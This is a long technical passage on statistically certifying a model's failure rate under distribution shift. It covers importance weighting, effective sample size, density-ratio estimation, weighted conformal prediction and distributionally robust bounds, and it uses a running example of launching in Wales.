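Since the loss never exceeds 1, the variance of one weighted loss is at most E_P[w²], and the variance of an average over n tests is at most (1 + χ²)/n. The same reasoning for n tests drawn from Q itself gives 1/n. A weighted test of n inputs is therefore worth roughly

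n / (1 + χ²(Q‖P))

inputs drawn from Q, a figure known as the effective sample size.

For normal distributions the factor has a simple form. Let P be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let Q be the same curve shifted by μ. The density ratio is w(x) = e^(μx − μ²/2). The average of e^(tx) under P is e^(t²/2), so

E_P[w²] = e^(−μ²) · E_P[e^(2μx)] = e^(−μ²) · e^(2μ²) = e^(μ²).

| Shift from P to Q | 1 + χ² | What 3,000 tests are worth |
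|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 2.7 | 1,104 |
| 2 standard deviations | 55 | 55 |
| 3 standard deviations | 8,100 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 in each of 100 independent coordinates | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.00000004 |

At a shift of 3, an input at the centre of P has a weight of 0.011 and one at the centre of Q has a weight of 90. Only about four of the 3,000 tested inputs lie beyond the centre of Q, and they have to represent half of the inputs the model will receive in use.

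The last row of the table matters most for inputs with many features. A shift of half a standard deviation in one coordinate is small. Its factor is e^0.25 ≈ 1.28, and the best domain classifier that uses only that coordinate is wrong 40% of the time. But the factors multiply across independent coordinates, so the same shift in 100 coordinates gives a factor of e^25, and the best classifier that uses all 100 is wrong only 0.6% of the time. If failures depended on a single coordinate, weighting by that coordinate alone would be enough and would keep the factor at 1.28, but it is hard for the tester to know which coordinate that is.

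The effective sample size is only a guide, because it doesn't depend on which inputs fail. In the Welsh case, 1 + χ² is 25.9, so 3,000 tests have an effective sample size of 116. But every failure falls on an input with a weight of 500, so the variance of one weighted loss is about 25, compared with 0.0475 for the loss on a prompt drawn from Q. The 3,000 tests therefore give about as precise an estimate as six prompts drawn from Q.

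Testers often estimate the effective sample size from the sample, as (Σw)²/Σw². This formula never gives less than 1, so it cannot reproduce the 0.37 in the table. It also depends on which weights are in the sample. If a test sample contains no Welsh examples, all 3,000 weights are equal and the formula gives an effective sample size of 3,000.

### Bounds for known weights

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, turned these variances into guarantees, on the assumption that the tester knows the weights exactly. Let M be the largest weight and R̂_w the weighted average loss on n tested inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

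R_Q(f) ≤ R̂_w + 2M ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √( 2(1 + χ²) ln(1/δ)/n ).

The newer bound divides the largest weight, M, by n, and the second moment by n under a square root. An older style of bound uses only M and adds M√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) instead. In the Welsh case, for a test of 3,000 prompts with no failures, the older bound gives 12.4 at 95% confidence, which is uninformative because a failure rate can't exceed 1. The newer bound gives 0.33 + 0.23 = 0.56. With a million prompts, its two terms sum to 0.013.

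A clean test also permits a cruder argument that does slightly better here. No weight exceeds M, so

R_Q(f) ≤ M · R_P(f),

and a limit of 0.001 under P becomes 0.5 under Q.

Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error that depends on chi-squared. If the class contains a model that always fails, and the variance of the weights is at least M²/n, then with some fixed positive probability the weighted estimate for at least one model in the class is off by at least √(χ²/(4n)).

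Many natural pairs of distributions have unbounded importance weights. The blog post *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two normal distributions with unit variance whose means differ by 0.05. Their density ratio grows without limit in one tail, even though the distributions are nearly identical. The second moment of the weights is only about 1.0025, so weighting barely reduces the effective sample size.

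For such cases, Cortes and colleagues need only the second moment to be finite. Their bound then holds for a whole class of models at once, where p, the pseudo-dimension, plays the part of the VC dimension for graded losses:

R_Q(f) ≤ R̂_w + 2^(5/4) · √(1 + χ²) · [ (p ln(2en/p) + ln(4/δ)) / n ]^(3/8)

The drawback is that the last term shrinks more slowly than at a square-root rate. Halving it takes about 6.3 times as many tests, instead of four times. Even with p = 1 and no shift, the term is 0.32 for 3,000 tests at 95% confidence. *Relative deviation learning bounds and generalization with unbounded loss functions* (2019) later gave full proofs for losses of this kind.

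The second moment can also be infinite, as Cortes and colleagues show with two normal distributions that have the same centre. The variance of the weights is finite only if the standard deviation of P is more than about 0.71 times that of Q. At 0.75 times, 1 + χ² is 1.6. At or below the threshold it is infinite, so the effective sample size is zero however many tests the developer runs. The identity still holds, but a few extreme inputs dominate every average, and in their experiment a learner that used such weights did little better than guessing. A test set that covers the centre of real use well but varies less than real use can therefore be worse than one that is off-centre but wide.

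Practitioners often cap the weights. Capping the Welsh weight at 50 lowers the second moment from 25.9 to 1.15, which makes the estimate very stable, but its average is now 0.005 when the true failure rate is 0.05. A valid certificate has to add back the weight that the cap removed, E_P[max(w − 50, 0)], which is 0.045 here. Dividing by the sum of the weights is also common. It keeps each weight's share below 1 but biases the estimate. Cortes and colleagues prove that the normalized and unnormalized estimates are close with high probability when the second moment is finite.

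### Estimating the weights

In practice the tester doesn't know the density ratio and must estimate it using unlabelled inputs from P and Q. Densities are hard to estimate, especially with many features, so Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, estimate the ratio directly instead of estimating both densities and dividing.

One direct way to estimate the density ratio is to use a domain classifier that outputs c(x), the probability that x came from Q. The ratio is c(x)/(1 − c(x)), so an output of 0.5 gives a weight of 1 and an output of 0.8 gives a weight of 4. For a Welsh prompt, the correct output is 0.998, which gives a weight of about 500. A classifier that outputs 0.99 instead is off by less than 0.01, but its weight is only 99, and the estimated failure rate in Wales drops from 0.05 to 0.01.

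Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, split the error of a weighted estimate into two parts. One is ordinary sampling error, which more labelled tests reduce. The other is the bias from using an estimated weight ŵ in place of w:

| E_P[ (w − ŵ) ℓ ] | ≤ E_P|w − ŵ|

More labelled tests do not reduce this bias. It shrinks only if the estimated ratio improves, which takes more unlabelled inputs or a better ratio model. Enabe and Provasi force their network to satisfy identities that the true ratio must satisfy, such as having a mean of 1 under P. On real data, their certificate fell short of its stated confidence once, and the shortfall across data splits grew with the size of the label shift. Their ratio estimate assumed covariate shift, which did not hold in these data.

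Until recently, most theory of ratio estimation assumed a largest weight. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, drop that assumption. Their example has P uniform between 0 and 1 and Q with density −ln x, so that the ratio is infinite at 0 although 1 + χ² is only 2. They estimate the ratio in three steps. The first is to estimate

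φ(x) = Q(x) / ( (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x) ),

which compares Q with a mixture of P and Q and so can never exceed 1/α. Next they truncate the estimate a little below 1/α, and finally they convert it back with w = (1 − α)φ/(1 − αφ). They prove that the result converges to the true ratio at a near-optimal rate if some moment of the weights above the second is finite and φ is smooth enough. The number of unlabelled inputs must grow as a power of the number of labelled ones.

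Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, prove near-optimal convergence rates for estimating density ratios with neural networks, also without assuming that the ratios are bounded. They add that training often doesn't require weighting. If very large ratios are rare enough under P, the target error of a model fitted to source data alone shrinks nearly as fast as its source error.

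Neither result gives a tester a number for a particular sample. An optimal rate is the fastest that any method can guarantee over a class of smooth functions, and it can still be very slow. For a function of d variables with β derivatives, the standard rate for squared error is n^(−2β/(2β + d)), where n is the number of inputs. With two derivatives and 100 variables, halving the squared error takes about 67 million (2^26) times as many inputs.

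### Weights in the training of large networks

Importance weights can lose their effect when used to train a model. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights changed the networks early in training, but after enough passes through the data the results were indistinguishable from those without weighting. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) supplied a theory in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain the core of it with linear classifiers in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* Giving a training example a weight of 3 is like including it three times. Training with the usual loss ends at the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples, and copies of an example don't move that boundary.

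Wang and colleagues argue that the weights lose their effect because of the loss function, not the size of the network. Their replacement loss falls more slowly on examples the model already gets right, which preserves the weights' effect. It raised test accuracy by as much as 9% over the usual loss with the same weights. Other papers keep the usual loss. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) stops training early, and *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) applies the weights only to the last layer. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) re-estimates the weights throughout training and reports the best accuracy among weighting methods. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) keeps the weighted data close to the original data so that the weights do not concentrate on a few examples. This dispute is about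 training, so it does not affect testers who weight the results of a finished network.

### Prediction sets with weighted scores

The same weights can also correct conformal prediction, which keeps the failure rate fixed and widens the answers instead. It returns a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 90%. The tester first scores the model on n calibration inputs, with higher scores for worse errors. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score would not exceed the 90% quantile, computed over the calibration scores and one infinite score that stands in for the new input. The guarantee requires calibration inputs and new inputs from the same distribution.

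Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the coverage guarantee by weighting the scores. The score of calibration input xᵢ gets weight w(xᵢ)/(Σw + w(x)), where w is the ratio of test to training input density, Σw is its sum over the calibration inputs, and x is the new input. The infinite score gets weight w(x)/(Σw + w(x)). Constant factors in w cancel, so the method requires the density ratio only up to a constant.

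Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits and a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal sets contained the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% of the time with one. Using the correct weights raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, though it varied more from split to split, which they attribute to the smaller effective sample size.

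When the method has no relevant data, its prediction set becomes uninformative, but the coverage guarantee still holds. Suppose the 3,000 calibration prompts contain no Welsh and a Welsh prompt arrives. Its share of the total weight is 500/(2,850 + 500), or 15%. Because more than 10% of the total weight is then at infinity, the 90% quantile is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) proves that large weights can inflate the set in this way without reducing coverage. Errors in the weights can reduce coverage, by at most E_P|w − ŵ|, the same quantity that limits the bias of a weighted failure rate.

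The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration samples the tester might have drawn. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a guarantee for the sample actually drawn, by aiming for somewhat higher coverage than required, and extends it to capped and estimated weights. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares three shifts that have equal effective sample sizes but differ about twofold in the variance of the coverage. The variance was 0.246/n when the large weights fell on large errors, 0.206/n when they were unrelated to the errors, and 0.114/n when they fell on small errors.

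### One test for many environments

So far P has been given, but a developer who writes the test can choose P to serve several targets at once. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, work out how large a test this requires. The developer has m environments with known input distributions Q₁, …, Q_m and wants to estimate the model's risk in each, so that all m estimates are within ε of the true risks with probability at least 1 − δ.

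If the environments have nothing in common, the cost grows in proportion to m/ε². The proof uses environments that each consist of one input found nowhere else, so a test in one of them reveals nothing about the others. For environments that overlap, they define the chi-squared radius

V = min over P of max over i of χ²(Qᵢ‖P),

which measures how well the best single test distribution covers all the environments. Their main theorem puts a sufficient number of tests at a constant times

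(1 + V) · ln(m/δ) / ε².

The number of environments now enters only through a logarithm. The protocol is short:

1. Choose the P that attains V, or nearly does.
2. Draw n inputs from P, run the model on each and record the losses.
3. For each environment i, multiply every loss by Qᵢ(x)/P(x).
4. Divide the weighted losses into B equal blocks, average each block, and report the median of the block averages as the risk in environment i.

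Each weighted loss has the right mean, by the identity, and a variance of at most 1 + V. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of a block of s losses is off by more than ε with probability at most (1 + V)/(sε²), which is 1/8 if s = 8(1 + V)/ε². The median of the block averages is off by more than ε only if at least half of them are. With B proportional to ln(m/δ), this has probability at most δ/m, so a union bound over the m environments gives a total failure probability of at most δ. The estimator uses the median because one huge weight could ruin a plain average but affects only one block.

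The constants matter in practice. Suppose P is uniform over a pool of prompts and each environment is uniform over some half of the pool, so every weight is 0 or 2 and V is at most 1. For ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, each block needs 6,400 tests, and a standard tail bound requires about 2.4 ln(m/δ) blocks.

| Environments | One shared test | A separate test for each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96,000 | 27,000 |
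| 1,000 | 154,000 | 2,120,000 |

With 20 environments, testing each one separately is cheaper. With 1,000, the shared test costs a fourteenth as much.

Wu and colleagues also prove that the two main factors cannot be avoided in general. There are families with V at most 1 for which every protocol, even one that chooses each input based on earlier results, needs a number of tests proportional to ln(m)/ε². The result for the other factor covers any protocol that draws its inputs independently from a fixed P. Let S be the largest second moment E_P[(Qᵢ/P)²] among the environments, which is at least 1 + V. The proof constructs two models that fail on input x with probabilities ½ + θ(x) and ½ − θ(x), where θ(x) = ε · w(x)/S and w is the density ratio of the worst-covered environment. Their risks in that environment differ by 2ε, but they behave so similarly on inputs from P that telling them apart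 takes at least about S/(256ε²) tests.

The proof of this lower bound needs an overlap condition, that every weight is below a small constant times S/ε, because ½ ± θ(x) must be a probability. Without such a condition, chi-squared can exaggerate how much testing is needed. Suppose an environment agrees with P except on one region, which has probability 0.001 in the environment and one in a billion under P. The weight there is a million and chi-squared is about 1,000, but a tester who ignores the region misjudges the risk by at most 0.001. Wu and colleagues extend the lower bound to adaptive protocols under a similar condition and leave open whether it holds without one.

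The theory also covers infinitely many environments. The tester picks a finite set of distributions such that every environment is within total variation distance ε/2 of one of them, and runs the protocol on that set. One example is a sequence of k zeros and ones in which each digit is 1 with the same unknown probability θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is an environment. The sequence could represent a session of k messages in which 1 marks a Welsh message and nobody knows how common Welsh will be. A grid of θ values spaced ε/(2k) apart is fine enough, and it contains on the order of k/ε distributions.

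A good P for this family gives each sequence a probability proportional to the highest probability that any θ gives it. For k = 2, those highest probabilities are 1 for 00, 1 for 11, and ¼ each for 01 and 10. They sum to 2.5, so P gives the four sequences probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and no density ratio exceeds 2.5. In general the largest ratio is the sum itself, which grows only like √k, and V is smaller than the sum. The number of tests is therefore at most proportional to

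√k · ln(k/(εδ)) / ε²,

although there are 2^k sequences and the model's failures may follow any pattern among them. For k = 100 the sum is about 13.

The number of tests the protocol needs grows with 1/ε², so it suits moderate failure rates better than rare ones. With 1,000 half-pool environments and ε = 0.0005, it needs about 1.5 billion tests. If the model passes every test, the crude argument with the largest weight needs far fewer. Testing 3,000 prompts from the whole pool without a failure limits the failure rate to 0.002 in every half-pool environment at once, however many there are. Similarly, testing 3,000 sequences of length 100 without a failure gives a limit of about 0.013 for every θ.

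All of this requires the developer to know each environment's probability distribution before designing the test. Wu and colleagues assume that the family of distributions is fully known and leave partly specified families to future work. Their guarantees also cover only the average risk in each environment, and they prove that black-box testing cannot in general certify correctness on every input.

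## Uncertainty sets that reweight the tested population

Weighting requires the density ratio, and the shared test for many environments requires a list of target distributions. A developer who has neither may still be willing to assume a bounded shift. Distributionally robust optimisation gathers every distribution within a radius ρ of P into an uncertainty set and takes the largest risk in the set, the distributionally robust risk:

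R_ρ(f) = max R_Q(f), over all Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ.

If the real target distribution is in the set, its risk cannot exceed R_ρ(f).

The choice of D determines which distributions the set contains. A cap on the density ratio, a KL radius and a chi-squared radius all admit only distributions that reweight inputs P can produce. Birrell and Shen (2026) point out in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* that such sets cannot account for a change in the support. Among the f-divergences used here, only total variation also admits distributions that put probability on inputs P cannot produce.

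### The worst failure rate within a radius

For a pass/fail test the maximum is easy to find. Let p be the failure rate under P and q the failure rate under Q. For a given q, the divergence of Q from P is smallest when Q multiplies the probability of every failing input by q/p and that of every passing input by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Varying the factor within either group cannot reduce the divergence, because an f-divergence averages a convex function of these factors. The smallest divergence is therefore the divergence between two coins that land on "fail" with probabilities q and p.

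This gives an answer for each set:

- If no density ratio exceeds M, the worst rate is again Mp.
- If total variation is at most ρ, the worst rate is again p + ρ.
- If chi-squared is at most ρ, then (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)) ≤ ρ, so the worst rate is p + √(ρp(1 − p)).
- If KL is at most ρ, the worst rate is the larger solution of q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = ρ, which takes a few steps of trial and error on a calculator.

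None of these bounds can exceed 1. They all increase with p, so a tester can replace p with the 95% upper confidence limit from a clean test, and the resulting bound holds with the same 95% confidence.

| Assumption about Q | Worst rate if p = 0.001 | Worst rate if p = 0.0001 | Clean tests needed to certify 0.001 under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 10 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 30,000 |
| Total variation at most 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.0501 | impossible |
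| Chi-squared at most 1 | 0.033 | 0.010 | 3 million |
| KL at most 0.1 | 0.0375 | 0.0226 | more than 10⁴⁷ |

The last two columns show that when the failure rate under P falls to a tenth of its value, the worst-case rate falls to a tenth under a ratio cap, about a third under chi-squared, and 60% under KL, and hardly changes under total variation. With a KL radius of 0.1, certifying one failure in 1,000 would require a failure rate under P of about 10⁻⁴⁷. No test could establish a rate that low, even though 0.1 is about half the KL divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 80% of the time.

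Total variation behaves this way because it lets Q put probability outside the support. Even if p were zero, 5% of the inputs under Q could be new ones that all fail. The other three sets would then give a worst-case failure rate of zero, because they would have no failing input to reweight.

The four radii in the table are arbitrary, so the rows don't show which set is best. The Welsh launch allows a fairer comparison, because each set can have the smallest radius that contains it: a ratio of 500, a total variation of 0.0499, a chi-squared of 24.9 or a KL of 0.262. If the developer knew that the failure rate under P was exactly 0.0001, all four sets would give a worst-case rate of 0.05, the true rate in Wales. This is because the failures are exactly the Welsh prompts, which makes the launch the worst member of every set. But the developer knows only that the failure rate under P is below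 0.001. With that limit, the worst-case rate is 0.051 for total variation, 0.077 for KL, 0.16 for chi-squared and 0.5 for the ratio cap.

### Conditional value at risk

The ratio cap can also be described in terms of subpopulations, which is easier to discuss with people who don't work with divergences. A distribution Q whose density ratio to P never exceeds M = 1/α can be any subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of P. For M = 10, the guarantee covers every group that makes up at least a tenth of the tested population, including groups nobody has identified.

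The worst such Q puts the maximum weight on the cases with the highest losses until it has used up all its probability. It therefore consists of the worst fraction α of cases, and its risk is their average loss. Finance calls this quantity the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It has a formula that requires no sorting:

CVaR_α = min over η of { η + (1/α) E_P[ max(ℓ − η, 0) ] }

Here ℓ is the loss on a random case, and the best η is the cut-off above which the worst fraction α lies.

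Suppose graders give 90% of a model's answers a loss of 0, 6% a loss of 0.2 and 4% a loss of 0.7. The average loss is 0.04. The worst tenth of cases contains all the losses, so its average is 0.4. The worst twentieth consists of the 4% with a loss of 0.7 and a further 1% with a loss of 0.2, so its average is 0.6. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.2, the formula also gives 0.2 + 20 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.6. For a pass/fail test with a failure rate of p = 0.001, the worst tenth contains every failure, so its average is 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, as in the table.

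Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use this case to explain the family. The worst case within any f-divergence radius is a worst-case mixture of CVaRs at different values of α, though they say it is difficult to match a given radius to a subpopulation size.

### The dual formula and its multiplier

Graded losses make the maximum over Q harder, because there are infinitely many ways to spread the weight. A general formula replaces it with a minimum over two numbers. Let φ be the function that defines the divergence, such as w ln w for KL, and let φ*(s) be the largest value of st − φ(t) over all t. Then

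R_ρ(f) = min over λ ≥ 0 and η of { λρ + η + E_P[ λ φ*((ℓ − η)/λ) ] }.

A certificate needs only an upper bound on the risk, and that half of the proof is short. Let Q be any distribution in the set, with density ratio w. Since w has a mean of 1 under P, the risk under Q is η + E_P[w(ℓ − η)]. By the definition of φ*, the product w(ℓ − η) is at most λφ(w) + λφ*((ℓ − η)/λ) for every input. The average of φ(w) under P is the divergence, which is at most ρ, so the expression in braces is an upper bound on the risk for every choice of λ and η. Proving that the best choice gives exactly the maximum risk requires conditions. *Repair-Based Duality for Distributionally Robust Optimization via Conditional-Moment Optimal Transport* (Chen and Roth, 2026) works out these conditions for wider classes of sets.

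The multiplier λ sets the penalty for divergence from P. When λ is high, the penalty for putting extra weight on a high-loss input exceeds the added loss, so the worst-case Q stays close to P. As λ falls, Q concentrates on the inputs with the highest losses. At the optimum, λ is also the rate at which the worst-case risk rises as the radius grows. The variable η keeps the total probability at 1.

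For KL the minimum over η can be done by hand, which leaves

R_ρ(f) = min over λ of { λρ + λ ln E_P[ e^(ℓ/λ) ] }.

With a tested failure rate of p = 0.001 and a radius of ρ = 0.1, the best λ is about 0.273. Failing inputs then get a weight of 37.5 and passing inputs a weight of 0.96, which gives a worst-case failure rate of 0.0375. Increasing the radius by 0.01 would raise that rate by about 0.0027. Using λ = 0.3 instead gives 0.038, which is slightly higher but still a valid upper bound.

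Chi-squared allows an even simpler limit for graded losses. The change in risk is E_P[(w − 1)(ℓ − R_P)], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it by the standard deviation of w times that of ℓ:

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + √ρ · (standard deviation of the loss under P)

Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, define chi-squared with a factor of ½, as Duchi and Namkoong do, so they write √(2ρ) where √ρ appears here. A radius of 1 in the table corresponds to a radius of 0.5 in their papers.

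### Choosing the radius

Duchi and Namkoong call a general theory for choosing the divergence and radius an important open question, and they offer two heuristics for choosing them in training. The first sorts the training data by the value to be predicted, splits it into five groups and holds back a fifth of each. The developer trains with several radii and divergences and keeps the combination with the lowest loss on the worst held-back group. The second tunes on a small extra dataset from a population known to be harder than average. In their simulations, both heuristics performed well on the worst subpopulation, with moderately worse average performance. They note that the formal guarantee covers only shifts inside the chosen set, and neither heuristic shows that the real target is in it.

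CVaR suggests another way to choose M, based on the smallest group that the developer wants to protect. This is a policy decision, so it needs no estimate of Q. However, the guarantee weakens quickly as that group gets smaller. Protecting every group that makes up at least 1% of the tested population means M = 100, which raises a certified limit of 0.001 to 0.1.

Some published radii are large enough only to allow for the sampling error of a test on P. In one line of work, the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the sample grows, and Duchi and Namkoong explain that the purpose of the resulting set is to give a confidence limit on the risk under P. The set does not protect against a shift of fixed size, so a guarantee that uses such a radius covers only the source distribution.

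The choice of divergence also affects how much data is needed. Duchi and Namkoong study divergences whose defining function grows like w^k, where k = 2 is chi-squared and k close to 1 is close to KL. When they fit a model to n examples, its excess worst-case risk shrinks like n^(−1/2) for k of 2 or more, up to logarithmic factors. It shrinks like n^(−1/3) for k = 1.5 and n^(−1/11) for k = 1.1, so halving it at k = 1.1 takes about 2,000 times as many examples. They prove that no method can do better in general. Sets with smaller k allow more extreme reweightings, and estimating their effect depends on rare, high losses.

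### How large a shift a result survives

A developer who cannot justify any radius can instead ask how far Q must move before the result fails. Suppose the failure rate under P is 0.001 and the product is acceptable up to 0.01. From the formulas above, the result holds for any Q with a density ratio up to 10, a total variation up to 0.009, a chi-squared up to 0.081 or a KL up to 0.014. The shift to the nearest bad Q is small, since someone who knew which inputs fail would need about 210 inputs from that Q to bring the odds against P to 20 to 1.

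Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, put this idea on a scale from 0 to 1. Their s-value is the largest e^(−KL(Q‖P)) among all Q under which a chosen quantity reaches zero. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough to reverse the finding, and a value near 0 means that only a huge one could. For the mean of a variable Z, it equals

s = min over λ of E_P[ e^(λZ) ],

which a computer can estimate from a sample by replacing the expectation with an average. Taking Z as the loss minus the acceptable rate of 0.01 gives s = e^(−0.014), or about 0.986.

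Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, though they prefer to use s-values for ranking and say that a threshold should depend on the shifts one expects. The 0.6 threshold is too strict for rare failures. An s-value of 0.6 corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.51, and a model with a failure rate of 0.001 would stay within the acceptable rate under every shift of that size only if the acceptable rate were at least about 0.13.

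Gupta and Rothenhäusler's more useful proposal is to let only some variables shift. They compute the s-value over distributions in which the frequencies of a variable E's values change but the distribution of everything else given E does not. They try this on Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets from 1973 that have nearly the same fitted line and p-value but look very different when plotted. In the first dataset, the slope has an s-value of 0.465 if everything may shift and 0 if only the horizontal variable may, so no change in that variable's distribution alone can remove the trend. In the second, whose points follow a smooth curve, both values are 0.63. The paper also describes work by Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), who compute a machine learning model's worst-case risk when the user specifies which conditional distributions may shift, and measure the shift with the limiting divergence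 that corresponds to a ratio cap.

As an example of such a restriction, suppose that only the mix of languages can change. In testing, 95% of prompts are in English, with a failure rate of 0.0005, and 5% are in other languages, with a failure rate of 0.0105, so the overall rate is again 0.001. The overall rate reaches 0.01 when the share of other languages rises to 95%. This shift has a KL divergence of 2.65, nearly 200 times the unrestricted figure, and an s-value of 0.07. The overall rate can never exceed 0.0105, the failure rate for other languages. These results require the additional assumption that the failure rate within each language group stays the same.

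The formulas can also run in a third direction, with the radius and the acceptable rate fixed and the required test result unknown. Conformal prediction uses them this way. Its answer sets fail when they miss the correct answer, and Cauchois and colleagues (2020), whose work Gupta and Rothenhäusler also summarize, proposed controlling the coverage in the worst case over any f-divergence radius. Suppose a tester wants 90% coverage under every Q in the set, and has enough calibration data to ignore sampling error. The miss rate under P must then be low enough that its worst case is 0.1:

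| Assumption about Q | Miss rate allowed under P | Quantile of the calibration scores |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation at most 0.05 | 0.050 | 95.0% |
| KL at most 0.1 | 0.0166 | 98.3% |
| Density ratio at most 10 | 0.010 | 99.0% |
| Chi-squared at most 1 | 0.0085 | 99.2% |

Unlike the weighted method of Tibshirani and colleagues, this method requires no density ratios, but it enlarges the answer set for every input, even when there is no shift. It also relies on the largest calibration scores, and with 3,000 scores, only about 25 lie above the 99.2% quantile.

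### An objection for pass/fail losses

The worst-case formulas depend only on the radius and the model's failure rate. Two models that each fail on one prompt in 1,000 therefore get the same worst case, even if one fails only on Welsh prompts and the other on unrelated prompts. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) raised this as an objection to using the approach for classification in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* Within an f-divergence radius, the worst Q moves weight from passed inputs to failed ones, and it doesn't matter which failed inputs receive it. The worst-case failure rate therefore increases with the ordinary rate until the worst-case rate reaches 1, so choosing a classifier by robust risk selects the same one as choosing by ordinary risk.

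Developers train classifiers with smooth substitutes for the pass/fail loss, and Hu and colleagues extend the result to these losses. If the class contains all functions, some robust optimum makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier for P. If the class is limited and its classifiers output a single number, each robust solution also solves ordinary training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss is more sensitive to outliers, which can make the classifier worse.

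The objection is less serious for a certificate than for training, because a limit of 0.033 is still correct. But the robust calculation adds no evidence about the model beyond the measured failure rate, so removing a concentration of failures in one language does not lower the limit unless it also lowers that rate.

The remedy that Hu and colleagues propose is the same kind of restriction as in the language example. The user sorts the data into groups, and only the proportions of the groups may change. For a chi-squared radius ρ that is not too large, the worst-case risk is then

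R_P(f) + √ρ · √( Σ p_z (R_z − R_P(f))² ),

where p_z is the share of group z under P and R_z is the model's risk in that group. The second term measures how unevenly the model performs. With the two language groups and ρ = 1, the worst rate is 0.0032, a tenth of the unrestricted 0.033. A model with equal failure rates in both groups would have a worst rate of 0.001.

The experiments used linear classifiers on eight datasets, with a KL radius of 0.5 and shifts in class proportions. On a dataset of census incomes, ordinary training gave an error of 15.3% without a shift and 30.4% in the worst case over class proportions. The corresponding errors were 15.4% and 30.4% for unrestricted robust training, and 18.7% and 19.1% for training against the group-based set. The group-based method had a clearly lower worst-case error on seven of the eight datasets, and on all four datasets where finer subcategories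 could shift. The shifts in training and evaluation came from the same set, so the experiments tested whether the method achieves its own objective.

Somebody still has to choose the groups, and Hu and colleagues suggest using class labels or the time and place of collection, because data collected together are likely to shift together. If a group is too broad, the mix of data within it can also shift. For example, if the 5% of prompts in other languages include one Welsh prompt in 500, a launch in Wales changes the failure rate within that group, and the certificate no longer applies.

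The same choice arises when developers train language models on human preferences. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) minimize the worst-case loss over distributions within a KL or Wasserstein radius of a set of preference judgments. An earlier method they discuss optimizes for the worst weighting of groups of people and needs a separate dataset for each group, whereas theirs needs no group labels. They report better results than ordinary training for Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters when the reward that scored the answers differed from the one that generated the training preferences. Their loss is graded, so the equivalence for pass/fail losses does not directly apply, and they changed the preferences by swapping one automated scorer for another.

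### Whether real shifts look like this

Robust training works as intended on some simulated shifts. Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers on 100 simulated examples and then gradually rotated the rule that generated the labels. Without rotation, ordinary training had the lowest average loss. Under large rotations the order reversed, and the method with the largest uncertainty set did best.

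Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied naturally occurring shifts in five tabular datasets, three from the US census and two about traffic. They trained models on one place or year and tested them on another. For example, one task was to predict from census answers whether a person earns more than $50,000, with training data from California and test data from Puerto Rico. They compared 22 methods on seven selected shifts, one of them artificial, with 200 settings for each method, and trained more than 86,000 models. Five of the methods were distributionally robust, of which two used a CVaR set, two used a chi-squared set and one used named groups.

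Most of the accuracy loss came from concept shift. The study examined 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, and split each fall between covariate shift and concept shift. Concept shift was the main cause in 80% of these pairs according to the introduction, and in 87% according to a more detailed count later in the paper. When the target was Puerto Rico, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 71.4%, and concept shift accounted for 89% of the fall. Adding a variable for how well a person speaks English reduced the fall to 2.1 points, but the same variable made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota.

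Reweighting sets can contain some concept shifts, because they reweight input-answer pairs. In California, people with the same recorded age, job and education include both high and low earners, so giving more weight to the low earners can approximate the distribution in Puerto Rico. But when the content filter's operator reversed its policy, the posts received a label that had never occurred with them under P. The density ratio is therefore infinite, and no KL, chi-squared or ratio set of any radius contains the change.

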